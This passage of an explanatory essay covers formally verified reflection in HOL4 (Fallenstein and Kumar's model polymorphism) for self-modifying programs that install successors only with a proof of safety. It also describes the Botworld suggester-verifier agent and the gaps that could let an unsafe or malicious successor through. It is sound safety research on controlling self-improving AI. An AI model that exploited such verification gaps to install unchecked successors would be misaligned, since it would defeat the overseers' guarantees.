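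If each version requires a sentence with one fewer type variable than the sentence proved about itself, this repeats the descent from T₇, and the last version can assume nothing. A single sentence with a number variable n would be better than a separate sentence for each number of cardinals. But HOL cannot quantify over types, so no formula of this kind can express "there are n inaccessible types, each larger than the last".

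### Nested cardinals inside one type

HOL can, however, quantify over the subsets of a single type, because a subset is just a predicate. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore look for the smaller cardinals inside μ. They define LCA, which takes a number and a subset of μ, by two clauses:

LCA 0 X ⟺ U(:ind) ≼ X
LCA (t + 1) X ⟺ strongly_inaccessible X ∧ (∃Q. LCA t Q ∧ Q ≺ X ∧ Q ⊆ X)

The symbol ≼ means "is at most as large as". For the whole of μ, the first few cases are:

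- *LCA 0 U(:μ)* means that ind fits into μ. This involves no large cardinal, and it is true if μ is ind itself.
- *LCA 1 U(:μ)* means that μ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset into which ind fits. This is equivalent to the assumptions of the single-step reflection theorem, strongly_inaccessible U(:μ) and U(:ind) ≺ U(:μ).
- *LCA 2 U(:μ)* means that μ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset Q that is also strongly inaccessible, and that Q has a still smaller subset into which ind fits.

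In general, LCA t U(:μ) means there are at least t nested inaccessible cardinals above ind, with μ as the largest. LCA 3 therefore implies LCA 2, which implies LCA 1. Since t is an ordinary number variable, a formula can begin with "for every t, if LCA t U(:μ)".

### A model with one cardinal fewer

Everything else depends on one result, which Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves in HOL4:

for every t, if LCA (t + 1) U(:μ), then inner HOL has a model in which ⌜LCA t U(:μ)⌝ is true.

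The reduction theorem, which turns an inaccessible type into a universe of sets, makes it possible to see why this is true and why one cardinal is lost:

1. By LCA (t + 1), μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than ind. Its elements can therefore serve as the sets of a reflective model, as in the single-step theorem.
2. LCA (t + 1) also provides a subset Q of μ that is smaller than μ and for which LCA t Q holds.
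3. By the reduction theorem, any collection of elements of μ that is smaller than μ makes up a set in μ. So there is a set x whose members are exactly the elements of Q.
4. In inner HOL, "μ" is just the name of a type variable, which can stand for any non-empty set. Let it stand for x.
5. Since LCA t is true of Q, ⌜LCA t U(:μ)⌝ is true in the model.

Line 5 requires sets to have the same sizes inside the model as outside it. A set is uncountable if there is no one-to-one function from it to the natural numbers, so a model that lacked some functions could make a countable set look uncountable. That cannot happen here because a function type in HOL stands for the set of all functions between the sets concerned.

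The letter μ now has two meanings. In outer HOL it is the type whose elements serve as sets, while in the model it is the single set x, which is smaller. The missing cardinal is the outer μ, which is too large to be a set in its own universe. Different values of t may require different choices of Q, and so slightly different models.

For example, when t is 0, LCA 1 provides a Q that ind fits into but that need not be inaccessible. In the model, we know only that ind fits into "μ", and this is LCA 0.

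### The iterable principle

With this result, the program can prove the following theorem for any predicate Safe that contains no type variables:

∀v. (thyof inner_ctxt, []) |- ⌜∀t. LCA t U(:μ) ⇒ Safe t v⌝ ⇒
∀t. LCA (Suc t) U(:μ) ⇒ Safe t v

In the quoted sentence, v is the numeral for the outer number v, as in uniform reflection, and t is a variable of inner HOL. To derive the theorem, we fix a number v.

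1. Suppose that inner HOL proves ⌜∀t. LCA t U(:μ) ⇒ Safe t v⌝.
2. Take any number t, and suppose that LCA (t + 1) U(:μ) holds.
3. Then inner HOL has a model in which ⌜LCA t U(:μ)⌝ is true, where the inner variable t has the same value as the outer one.
4. By the soundness theorem, the sentence from line 1 is true in this model for every number, including t. So ⌜Safe t v⌝ is true in the model.
5. By the certificate theorem, Safe t v is true outside the model as well.

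The restriction on type variables matters in line 5. If Safe contained μ, it would be about the set x inside the model but about a larger type outside it, and the two statements might not agree.

Fallenstein and Kumar also describe a simpler principle in which t is a fixed numeral. The slides of a later talk, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017), present the automation in this form, deriving "LCA (k + 1) implies P" from a proof of "LCA k implies P". A system that relied on the fixed version would have to choose the value of k for which its successors must supply proofs. If it required proofs for k = 7, it could itself be justified only from LCA 8, so its own creator would have had to accept a weaker guarantee. Moving the quantifier inside the quotation marks removes the choice, because a single proof then covers every value of t.

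An external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) knew of no earlier system that could support an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose mechanised logic. The reviewer noted that stratifying a logic by inaccessible cardinals was an older idea. Bruno Barras, for example, had used it in the proof assistant Coq. The reviewer considered the link to self-updating software and the working machinery for such towers to be new.

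### The first system passes its own test

Let Safe t v mean that the system v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Safe 0 v means only that v itself never overwrites the file while it runs. The engineer can prove Safe 0 v₀ for the initial system v₀ by ordinary program verification.

The replacement mechanism of v₀ installs a candidate v only if somebody supplies an inner proof of

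∀t. LCA t U(:μ) ⇒ Safe t v

We call this the test sentence for v. The definitions are not circular, even though v₀ contains a sentence about safety and the engineer wants to prove that v₀ is safe. "Safe" describes what programs do when they run, and v₀ contains the test sentence only as syntax, which it compares with the last line of a proof.

Given Safe 0 v₀, the claim Safe (t + 1) v₀ is true exactly if Safe t v is true for every candidate v that v₀ accepts, since installing v uses up one update. The engineer can now prove the test sentence for v₀ itself:

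- If t = 0, the claim is Safe 0 v₀, which is already established.
- If t = s + 1, assume LCA (s + 1) U(:μ), and let v be any candidate that v₀ accepts. There is an inner proof of the test sentence for v, so by the iterable principle, LCA (s + 1) U(:μ) implies Safe s v. Since v was arbitrary, Safe (s + 1) v₀ follows.

Reflection makes the assumption one cardinal stronger than the one in the candidate's proof. But the engineer's claim is about v₀, which has one more update ahead of it than v, so the claim may assume one more cardinal. The two changes cancel, and the result for v₀ has exactly the form required of v₀'s successors. HOL4 has checked the iterable principle, but Fallenstein and Kumar give the argument about v₀ in prose.

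Suppose next that v₁ is an improved version with the same replacement mechanism. Its developers have to prove the test sentence for v₁ in inner HOL, and they can repeat the engineer's argument with v₁ in place of v₀. This argument needs the iterable principle as a theorem of inner HOL. The principle is provable there because its proof uses only the ordinary axioms, and the cardinals appear as a condition inside the theorem. The single-step theorem also had such a condition, which made it useless to a successor that had to prove "v is safe" outright. Here the test sentence itself begins with the condition, so the proof doesn't have to remove it.

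There is no slack in this bookkeeping. Suppose that v₁ had a slightly more lenient mechanism and accepted any v with a proof of

∀t. LCA (t + 1) U(:μ) ⇒ Safe t v

Trusting such a v for t updates requires a model in which LCA (t + 1) is true, and hence requires LCA (t + 2) outside the model. The engineer's argument then shows only that LCA (t + 2) implies Safe (t + 1) v₁, while the test sentence for v₁ allows only LCA (t + 1) as an assumption. The lenient v₁ would meet its own standard, but this argument could not be used to get v₀ to accept it.

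In their talk, Kumar and Fallenstein present the κ version of this cancellation, from parametric polymorphism, under the name "model polymorphism".

### Three updates

Suppose that LCA 3 U(:μ) holds. Then there are inaccessible sizes Q₁ and Q₂ such that

ind ≺ Q₁ ≺ Q₂ ≺ μ

and μ is inaccessible as well. Let v₀ install v₁, which installs v₂, which installs v₃, all with the same mechanism. The reasoning that the engineer can do in advance looks like this:

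| System | Assumption available | Inaccessible cardinals | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | LCA 3, in outer HOL | Q₁, Q₂, μ | Safe 3 v₀ |
| v₁ | LCA 2, in a model where "μ" stands for a set of size Q₂ | Q₁, Q₂ | Safe 2 v₁ |
| v₂ | LCA 1, in a model where "μ" stands for a set of size Q₁ | Q₁ | Safe 1 v₂ |
| v₃ | LCA 0, in a model where ind fits into "μ" | none | Safe 0 v₃ |

The engineer starts with the test sentence for v₀ and sets t to 3. To show Safe 3 v₀, the engineer moves to a model in which LCA 2 is true and applies the proof that came with v₁. That proof uses the same argument for t = 2, with a smaller model and the proof that came with v₂. The proof for v₂ does the same for t = 1.

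The descent ends at v₃, since Safe 0 v₃ is about the code of v₃ alone. Proving it requires no cardinals. The inner proof of the test sentence holds for every type μ, so one can replace μ with ind. Since LCA 0 U(:ind) is trivially true, this substitution gives an unconditional proof of Safe 0 v₃ for t = 0.

None of the four systems contains the number 3. If v₃ installs v₄, it uses the same test as v₀ did, and its proofs are no weaker. To cover v₄, the engineer assumes LCA 4 and sets t to 4 in the existing theorem. In the descent from T₇, by contrast, the number is part of the theory that each system uses.

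One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers was unimpressed by this advantage, arguing that repeatedly adding reflection axioms should reach any finite depth and would be an easier, if less satisfying, way around Gödel. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that finite approaches help "in a sense" but thought that they missed the underlying problem. MIRI wanted to know why the best available models of abstract reasoning fail when the reasoning is about itself. Its problem was not just reluctance to pick a big number for agents it was planning to run. If the only aim were a guarantee for 1,000 updates, the reviewer would have a point, since model polymorphism would also require assuming 1,000 cardinals.

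If no update ever changes the replacement mechanism, one cardinal is enough for any number of updates. Every version has an inner proof of its test sentence, so LCA 1 implies Safe 0 for each version by the iterable principle with t = 0. No version overwrites the file while it runs, and each passes the same mechanism to the next. This argument requires v₀ to check separately that the update leaves the mechanism unchanged.

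The further cardinals are needed for updates that change the proof checker. Suppose v₁ replaces the checker with a faster one that accepts proofs in a new format. A proof for v₂ in this format is not a derivation in inner HOL as outer HOL defines it, so the engineer's principle does not apply to it directly. The engineer's knowledge of v₂ comes entirely from the claim Safe 2 v₁, which covers everything v₁ permits, by whatever mechanism. Proving that claim requires LCA 3.

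### The assumption at the top

To show that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the engineer has to assume LCA t U(:μ) for every t. Neither HOL nor any successor proves this assumption. They prove only conditional sentences, and anyone who relies on these systems has to accept the condition.

The test sentence contains a number that can go down because the simpler alternative, putting the whole assumption into the sentence, can fail. With that alternative, candidates would have to prove "if LCA t U(:μ) for every t, then v is always safe". Reflection would then require a model in which LCA t is true for every t, and so a smaller subset of μ with the same property. If μ is the smallest size that has the property, there is no such subset.

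Fallenstein and Kumar remark that if a Mahlo cardinal exists, one can easily construct a model of HOL in which the top-level assumption is true. They call the cardinal's existence a "much stronger assumption" than they need, but say that it is not uncommon in set theory and that others have used it in studies of dependent type theory.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* explains a Mahlo cardinal as a strongly inaccessible cardinal κ such that there are exactly κ strongly inaccessible cardinals up to κ. The standard definition is stronger. It appears in *Stationary Sets*, the chapter of Jech's textbook *Set Theory* (2003) that the paper cites for the term. A set of ordinals below κ is closed unbounded if it has arbitrarily large elements below κ and contains all its limit points below κ. A set of ordinals below κ is stationary if it shares an element with every closed unbounded set. An inaccessible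 κ is Mahlo if the regular cardinals below it form a stationary set. The chapter mentions that this definition implies that κ is the κth inaccessible cardinal.

The consequence is strictly weaker. Let κ be the smallest cardinal that fits Fallenstein and Kumar's description, and let C be the set of limits of inaccessible cardinals below κ.

1. There are κ inaccessible cardinals below κ, so C is closed unbounded.
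2. Suppose that some member c of C were regular. As a limit of inaccessible cardinals, c is also an uncountable strong limit, so it would be inaccessible.
3. There would then be c inaccessible cardinals below c, so c would fit the description too. But c is smaller than κ, which was the smallest.
4. So C contains no regular cardinal, the regular cardinals below κ are not stationary, and κ is not Mahlo.

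Karagila (2025), in *Large Cardinals*, calls an inaccessible limit of inaccessible cardinals "2-inaccessible", which amounts to Fallenstein and Kumar's description. A 3-inaccessible cardinal is an inaccessible limit of 2-inaccessible ones, and the hierarchy continues through the infinite ordinals. Every Mahlo cardinal κ is κ-inaccessible, but the smallest κ that is κ-inaccessible is not Mahlo, so the description is much weaker than the definition of a Mahlo cardinal. This does not affect the result, because a Mahlo cardinal has the property they describe, and even that property is more than they need.

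The clauses of LCA imply that the assumption holds for every t exactly if μ is inaccessible and there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals between ind and μ. If κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … are the first inaccessible cardinals above ind, then μ can be the next inaccessible cardinal after all of them, but not their limit, which is a union of countably many smaller sets and so not regular. Someone who reasons in set theory instead of HOL does not need an inaccessible cardinal after all the κs. The conclusion Safe t v₀ does not mention μ, so one can use a type of size κ₁ for t = 1, one of size κ₂ for t = 2, and so on.

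For descending trust, Fallenstein and Soares need only one inaccessible cardinal κ to show that all the theories Tₙ are consistent, since the sets formed before stage κ are a model of every Tₙ. The axioms that distinguish these theories are about what is provable, and they are true in that model. By contrast, LCA t is the statement that t cardinals exist, so any model in which it is true must contain them.

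HOL does not need its universe of sets to be regular in size, so a weaker definition of LCA would also reduce how much set theory must be assumed. Suppose "uncountable strong limit" replaces "strongly inaccessible" in the second clause of LCA, and let ind be countable. Let B₁ be the set B from before, the union of the natural numbers and their repeated power sets. Let B₂ be built from B₁ in the same way, and so on. Each is an uncountable strong limit larger than the one before, so Bₜ satisfies the new version of LCA t. The union of them all is also a strong limit and satisfies the new version for every t.

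ZFC proves that all these sets exist. A model of HOL built from one of them can contain a copy of each smaller one, so the step from t + 1 to t should work as before. With this version, a mathematician who accepts ZFC could trust v₀ for any number of updates without assuming any large cardinals. The HOL4 proofs do not cover this version, because the reduction theorem they use starts from a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

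## What must still be taken on trust?

An engineer who wants to run v₀ on a real computer has to believe more than the iterable principle, including claims about mathematics, HOL4, the machine and the file. If one of these further beliefs is wrong, the result may be harmless, as when the program fails to produce its theorem or v₀ rejects a good update. In other cases, v₀ could install a program that overwrites the file.

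### Mistakes that only stop the proof

Because HOL4's kernel checks every step, bugs in most of the new code cannot produce a false theorem. If the ML function that quotes φ dropped a "not", the program would fail to prove its certificate theorem. The program would also stop if the user supplied a context whose definition of Safe did not match the outer one.

The final theorem also doesn't mention membership, to_inner or termsem. They occur only in its proof, so a bad definition of any of them cannot mislead readers of the theorem. Readers do have to understand what "provable" means. If its definition left out one of HOL's rules, the theorem would still be true but would cover fewer proofs. Kumar and colleagues could not have proved the soundness theorem if the definition had included an unsound rule.

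### The kernel and the cardinals

A bug in HOL4's kernel is more serious because it could make the system accept a false theorem. Harrison gives examples of such bugs from earlier versions of HOL, including one in the logic itself. A user could define a constant by a term containing a type variable that did not occur in the constant's type. For instance, let c be the truth value of "all objects of type α are equal". This is true if α has one element and false if α is bool, so the definition makes true equal to false.

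The soundness theorem was itself proved in HOL4, so a bug in HOL4 might have allowed a false proof of it. Harrison considered this worry for the corresponding theorem in HOL Light and gave two answers. First, a bug that nobody had noticed elsewhere seems unlikely to show up first in this particular proof. Second, HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal design. The second answer is more convincing, since a bug would have to occur in both systems to go unnoticed. An engineer would want a similar check of the HOL4 theorems about v₀.

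The kernel relies on the programming language, the compiler and the operating system that HOL4 runs on. Harrison knew of one weakness at this level in HOL Light. Strings were mutable in its language, OCaml, so code outside the kernel could in principle alter a name inside a finished theorem.

The cardinal assumption cannot make a HOL4 theorem false, because it appears in the theorem as a condition. It can still make v₀ unsafe, because the test sentence for a candidate v contains a similar condition:

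∀t. LCA t U(:μ) ⇒ Safe t v

If someone proved in HOL that no type satisfies LCA 1, then no type would satisfy LCA 2 or any later case, and the test sentence would follow from Safe 0 v alone. Then v₀ would accept a program that leaves the file alone but installs whatever anyone offers it, and the next update could overwrite the file.

If HOL cannot disprove that the cardinals exist, the file survives t updates, whether or not they do exist. Suppose that v₀ accepts v, and that v or a later version overwrites the file within t updates. HOL can reproduce this finite computation, so it proves that Safe t v is false. But the proof that came with v shows that LCA t U(:μ) implies Safe t v, so HOL also refutes LCA t U(:μ). As with Fallenstein's 2013 sequence of theories, the argument does not cover a requirement that something eventually happens.

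### From the theorem to the machine

The iterable principle assumes that a derivation of the test sentence exists. In practice, v₀ has only a proof checker's verdict. Users miss an update if the checker rejects a valid proof, but v₀ may install anything if it accepts an invalid one. The checker must also use the same context as the theorem, since an extra axiom could allow proofs that the theorem does not cover.

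Verifying a checker can leave a gap between the code that runs and the version that was proved correct. Harrison verified a copy of the HOL Light kernel rewritten in HOL. The original OCaml code compares memory addresses to avoid rebuilding terms that have not changed, and uses exceptions to signal clashes between variables. The copy leaves out the comparisons and replaces the exceptions with ordinary return values, so the proof could miss an error in either. The verified checker Candle closes this gap, but Fallenstein and Kumar did not connect a checker to their reflection principle. An external reviewer quoted by Soares pointed out that they did not seem to have implemented an executable checker for inner proofs within HOL, and that self-updating programs seem to need one.

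Harrison considers computers mechanically infallible for most practical purposes. Particles that strike a chip can cause errors, but engineers have established techniques for controlling these errors. A fault in the computer that runs HOL4 poses little danger, because the engineer can repeat the proof on another computer. But if the computer that runs v₀ has a fault, v₀ could accept a new version it would otherwise have rejected, and that version might be in control before anybody repeats the check.

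No proof can establish that Safe expresses what people want. Suppose that Safe rules out writing to the file but not deleting it. Every theorem would still be true and every successor could pass the test, but a successor could still delete the file. Later updates could correct this mistake, because a version that also forbids deletion still meets the old requirement. A requirement that is too strict is harder to correct, because a version that lets its successors do something Safe forbids cannot in general pass the test.

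### What the 2015 paper proves, argues and plans

HOL4 has checked the theorem that an inaccessible cardinal gives a universe of sets. It also checks the reflection principles that the program derives for each suitable predicate a user supplies. Safe is only a placeholder in these principles. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principle, though they call their work an "implementation of model polymorphism". They did not write or verify a system that replaces itself.

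The claim that v₀ passes its own test is an argument in prose, which takes up about a paragraph of the paper. To make it a theorem, somebody would have to:

- define programs and what happens when they run;
- define Safe for any number of updates;
- write v₀ and prove Safe 0 v₀;
- prove that v₀ installs a candidate only if the test sentence for it has an inner proof.

The developers of v₁ would also need to give v₀ an actual derivation in inner HOL. According to Harrison, it is straightforward to make a kernel like HOL Light's record its steps in a form that another program can check. The developers could therefore work in HOL4 as usual and record the proof. But their proof has to use the iterable principle, so the inner context would need definitions of HOL's own syntax, rules and semantics, as well as the definitions for the operating system. This is not obviously impossible, though it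 would be far larger than the example with v ≠ Suc t.

The paper mentions a self-modifying, self-verifying system only in its conclusion, as future work. The external reviewer noted the lack of a case study and warned that the approach might fail at scale in ways that are hard to predict. Soares agreed with the reviewer's overview.

### Four kinds of trust

In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff list four requirements for an agent that trusts its successors: indefinitely tiling trust, coherent quantified belief, reflective trust and naturalistic trust. They say their own methods meet only the first two. The HOL4 version seems to meet the same two, with some qualifications.

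*Indefinitely tiling trust* means that an agent can approve a successor that has the same power to approve further successors, and so on. Model polymorphism achieves this if the prose argument about v₀ is correct, but the guarantee for t updates still depends on LCA t.

*Coherent quantified belief* concerns the step from "for every n, φ(n) is provable" to "for every n, φ(n)", which uniform reflection allows. Here HOL4 has checked the theorem itself. The conclusion depends on a stronger cardinal assumption than the proofs could use, but in the argument about v₀ the update count compensates for the difference.

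*Reflective trust* would let an agent rely on its present reasoning at full strength, but the HOL4 version does not provide this. Suppose a system knows that inner HOL proves ψ, a statement about an encryption routine that has nothing to do with updates. Reflection gives the system only "LCA 1 U(:μ) implies ψ". The system cannot remove the condition, and neither could a better program, because of Löb's theorem. There is also no update count to make up for the condition. The system can still obtain ψ by replaying the proof, if it has the proof and not just the knowledge that one exists.

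*Naturalistic trust* treats reasoning as a physical process in machines. An agent would trust a computation because of how the machine works, whether the machine is its own or another's. Provability in HOL4 is a property of mathematical objects, and the theorems do not refer to machines. Under model polymorphism, an agent also trusts an exact copy's conclusion less than its own, which is hard to justify if both run on the same kind of hardware.

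Fallenstein and Soares went a little further in their 2014 model. Their agent allows for a probability that the boundary between it and its environment breaks down, so that its program no longer determines what it does next. The agent's calculation includes a separate expected utility for this case. An engineer could similarly define Safe to require safety under a list of hardware faults. Reflection would then apply to statements about those faults, but it would not show that the list is complete.

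### Do real agents reason by proof?

Several reviewers doubted that the Löbian obstacle matters for practical AI. One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers expected agents to reason heuristically, using logic where it is useful but not fundamentally working by proving theorems. Another thought the difficulty would probably disappear for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence humans use. That reviewer agreed with Paul Christiano's view in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*.

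These doubts affected funding. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. Its reviewers found the other work they assessed nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy called the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar a notable exception because the paper's one external reviewer suggested that it was technically impressive. However, its advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's research in this area was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

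Fallenstein and Soares conceded in 2014 that it is "not a realistic assumption" for an agent to reason about its environment through formal logic, but they considered it a reasonable starting point. Logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but it suits questions about source code, and they expected a self-improving system to use it when it needed very high confidence in a property of a future version. They also expected similar problems to arise in systems that don't use proofs. Their example was a system by Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle but had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

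Soares replied to the reviewers in 2016 that building practical AI out of reflective theorem provers was "in no way the goal". MIRI wanted to learn from the implementation and to encourage the developers of verification tools to support systems that change. It used logic because that was the main tool mathematicians had for claims such as "this program outputs 7", and it would gladly switch to a better one.

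Soares accepted that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would most likely avoid the problem. But he argued that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. This is a reason to study the idealised case, but it doesn't show that practical systems will have the problem. Soares also pointed out that humans mostly trust their own reasoning without trouble. The system by Christiano and colleagues is better evidence that the problem extends beyond proofs, although it too was a formal idealisation.

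The objection is weaker against the operating system than against the idealised agent. The engineer needs a proof of each update, but it does not matter how its author thinks. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes this division of labour for self-modifying systems. A language model may suggest both a change and a proof, and only a small mechanical checker needs to be trustworthy.

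One of Amin's examples is an interpreter that lets programs replace its rule for applying functions. The interpreter accepts a new rule only with a proof, checked in Lean, that the rule extends the old behaviour without altering it. One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The interpreter rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

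In this example the requirement is easy to state and concerns ordinary code. If the successor is a neural network, a proof might cover the program that loads it and the limits on what it can access. A proof that the network itself will behave well would need a formal definition of good behaviour. Soares thought people would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build.

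## What happened when the authors tried to build an agent with it?

Kumar and Fallenstein next tried to turn the prose argument about v₀ into a theorem about an actual system. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, funded this follow-up project, for which it recommended a grant of $36,750. By early 2017 they had a world for the agent, a design for the agent and part of a correctness proof, but not an agent that could replace itself.

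In *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*, Kumar (2016) explained that partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle existed as pen-and-paper proofs, but were not easy to implement because the available software had too little support for self-reference. The project would build a toy model of agents that use these solutions, both to find out where the difficulties lie and to interest the developers of theorem provers in the problem. Kumar and Fallenstein later described the concrete task as building an agent, in a simulated world called Botworld, that modifies itself into a provably safe agent of the same architecture.

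### A world in which programs are objects

Soares and Fallenstein had created Botworld in 2014. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change in discrete steps according to fixed rules, with each cell affected only by its own state and its neighbours. A cell is either a wall or a square that can hold robots and items. Each robot contains a small computer, which runs for a limited time in every step and leaves a command for the next step. Robots can move, pick up items and assemble new robots from parts. They can also inspect, reprogram or destroy one another.

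In the usual mathematical model of an agent, a policy π takes the history of observations and rewards and returns the next action. The policy sits outside the environment, where nothing can read or damage it. In Botworld, by contrast, how a robot arrives at its command can matter as much as the command. Suppose a second robot inspects the first and rewards it only if its program is "do nothing, ever". A robot that reasons about its options and then decides to do nothing gets no reward.

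Kumar and Fallenstein describe an agent inside its environment by the equation

πₙ(oₙ) = (aₙ₊₁, πₙ₊₁)

The current program πₙ takes the observation oₙ and computes both the next action and the program that will run next. Self-modification is therefore an ordinary part of the output, and an agent that does not modify itself returns its own program every time.

The original Botworld was a Haskell program whose robots had simple register machines. In the HOL4 version, the rules are a function called step from states to states, and the robots run CakeML programs. CakeML was a practical choice because it already had a formal semantics in HOL4 and a verified compiler. To compare actions the robot could take but doesn't, the formalisation uses a "state with a hole", which describes the whole world except for one robot's proposed action. If h is such a state, h(π, a) is the world in which the robot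 performs a and runs π from then on. A utility function u gives each outcome a score. For a pure safety requirement, u could be 1 if a certain robot survives and 0 if it doesn't.

### The suggester and the verifier

The agent follows the design that Fallenstein and Soares had described in 2014, with an untrusted suggester and a fallback action. Kumar and Fallenstein spell it out as a program with four steps:

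1. Run the default policy. This gives an action a, and a policy π to run next.
2. Run the suggester on the observation and on this default. It returns another action a′, another policy π′, and a theorem.
3. Check that the theorem has the correct form.
4. Output (π′, a′) if it does, and (π, a) if it doesn't.

The correct form is

u(h(π′, a′)) ≥ u(h(default))

so the theorem has to state that the proposal turns out at least as well as the default. A buggy or even malicious suggester should be able to do nothing worse than supply a useless theorem.

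In Kumar and Fallenstein's slides from January 2017, the suggester returned a proof, which the verifier had to check. The version with a theorem presumably leaves the checking to a theorem prover's kernel. If only the kernel can create theorems, the verifier just has to read what the theorem states, but the suggester must have no way to forge one.

If the suggester proposes installing a new agent of the same design, the theorem again requires a reflection principle for whatever the new agent will accept. The reflection library was meant to supply this principle through model polymorphism, which would require assuming one more inaccessible cardinal.

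The agent should also be able to "ratchet up" a minimum utility requirement. For instance, once it has proved that a plan guarantees a score of 10, it could install a successor whose default is that plan. Every later proposal would then have to guarantee a score of at least 10.

### What existed in early 2017

Kumar and Fallenstein listed the parts that the agent would need, most of which had come from the CakeML project and not from the grant:

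| Part | Role in the agent | State in January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| CakeML, with its verified compiler | the language of the robots' programs | available |
| Translator from HOL to CakeML | produces code with a proof that it matches its definition | available |
| Candle, a verified theorem prover | checks what the suggester proves | in progress |
| Translator from HOL4's logic to Candle | moves definitions and statements into inner HOL | available |
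| Model-polymorphism library | supplies the reflection principle | in progress |
| Botworld in HOL4 | the world that the theorems are about | written |
| Suggester-verifier | the agent itself | designed, with a partial proof of correctness |

The code for Botworld was on GitHub under the name Botworld.HOL, and a draft report was online. But the project had not produced the robot it set out to build, one that replaces itself on the basis of a proof. Kumar and Fallenstein were open about this in their slides, where they distinguished the "proposed project" from the "eventual project", which was to find out how far theorem-proving technology was from making such an agent possible, and to advance that technology.

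### Running code that arrives later

One difficulty was in step 2 of the agent's program, "run the suggester". The suggester is code that the agent receives as data, perhaps from a predecessor, and CakeML at the time had no verified way for a running program to execute new code. Kumar and Fallenstein therefore spliced the text of the suggester into the text of the agent. This works, but each new suggester makes a new program, so the correctness theorem has to cover every program that the splicing can produce instead of one fixed verifier. It also has to account for what the suggester's code might do to the code around it.

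The alternative was a primitive operation, usually called eval, that takes a program as data and runs it. Kumar and Fallenstein described its formal semantics and verified implementation as ongoing research.

### A proof that has to quote its whole world

The other difficulty was the size of the inner context. In the 2015 paper, Safe t v meant that v is not the successor of t, and the context needed little more than the natural numbers. A suggester's theorem is about Botworld, so the context needs an internal copy of Botworld and a definition of the utility function on its games. Since the robots run CakeML, the copy presumably has to include the semantics of a realistic programming language. The context also needs the machinery for model polymorphism, or the successor could not justify a successor of its own. All these definitions must exist in the copy of HOL that Candle uses.

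The 2015 library handled this poorly because its running time grew faster than linearly with the number of definitions. If the time grew with the square of the number, for example, a hundred times as many definitions would take ten thousand times as long. The growth is probably faster than linear because the library proves certificate theorems for each definition it replays, and a late definition can depend on many earlier ones.

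Kumar and Fallenstein's partial remedy was a second reflection library that "axiomatises as many definitions as possible". The slides give no details, but the reason this saves work is clear from how HOL4 constructs data types. It builds a type such as "square of the Botworld grid" from older types, using auxiliary constants and proofs, and then derives the properties that people use. A faithful replay has to repeat all of this. If the inner theory takes the useful properties as axioms, it can omit the auxiliary definitions and inner proofs.

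The drawback is that the soundness theorem does not cover new axioms, so someone has to prove separately that each one is true in the reflective model. Certificates alone cannot do this for an axiom with type variables. This may be why the remedy covered only "as many definitions as possible", though that is a guess.

They had also written automation for quoting, to "bridge the various levels". This work involves more levels than the 2015 paper. A theorem in HOL4 is about a robot whose memory contains CakeML data. The data represent a formula of inner HOL, and the formula is about Botworld and the successor in it. The successor's memory contains further data of the same kind. Each step from one level to the next requires a proof that the data represent the intended formula.

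### Four more person-years

In the January talk with Fallenstein, Kumar concluded that a self-improving Botworld agent "looks possible, but with more effort than anticipated". He estimated that it would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into the prerequisites. The grant could not have paid for anything like that, and the project unsurprisingly stopped where it did.

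Four person-years is a modest amount for a verification project, and the 25 before that went into tools with many other uses, though the total of 29 sounds prohibitive for a toy robot. The estimate does not cover a second agent in a second world, which would need its own formalisation and its own definitions to quote. Kumar and Fallenstein also thought that improvements to model polymorphism itself "would be nice", and hoped for agent designs that could handle reasoning without proofs.

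### What became of the code

No finished Botworld agent seems to have appeared. The reflection library, *hol-reflection*, is still online, and its instructions amount to fetching CakeML and running a build command. In January 2026, CakeML's *Projects* page listed neither the library nor Botworld, even under "currently idle projects".

Work on the prerequisites went better. In *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023), Kumar and six co-authors added the missing primitive, Eval, to CakeML. A running program can now compile new CakeML code, load it and call it, and the new code can call the old program's functions.

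The compilation itself was relatively easy, because CakeML's compiler is written in CakeML and can simply be included in the running program. The proof was the hard part. The compiler translates a program through eight intermediate languages, and there is a proof for each pass that the meaning stays the same. But what does a freshly loaded block of machine code mean in one of the languages in the middle? Sewell and colleagues answer this with an "oracle", an imaginary list of all the programs that Eval will run in the future:

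1. When the running program loads a block of machine code, the formal semantics takes the next program from the list.
2. It checks that compiling this program gives exactly the block in question.
3. It then treats the block as having the meaning of that program.

The oracle exists only in the proof, and the actual machine code never consults it.

Eval appears to close the gap that Kumar and Fallenstein identified in 2017, though this is an inference, because Sewell and colleagues wanted Eval for Candle, whose users constantly type in new proof code. With Eval, a fixed verifier could compile and run any suggester it is given. However, CakeML's type checker, which prevents ordinary code from forging a theorem, rejects programs that contain Eval because it cannot examine code that doesn't exist yet. CakeML's interactive loop works around this by type-checking each new piece of code just before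 running it, and Candle adds further checks to protect its kernel. An agent with an untrusted suggester would have to do the same.

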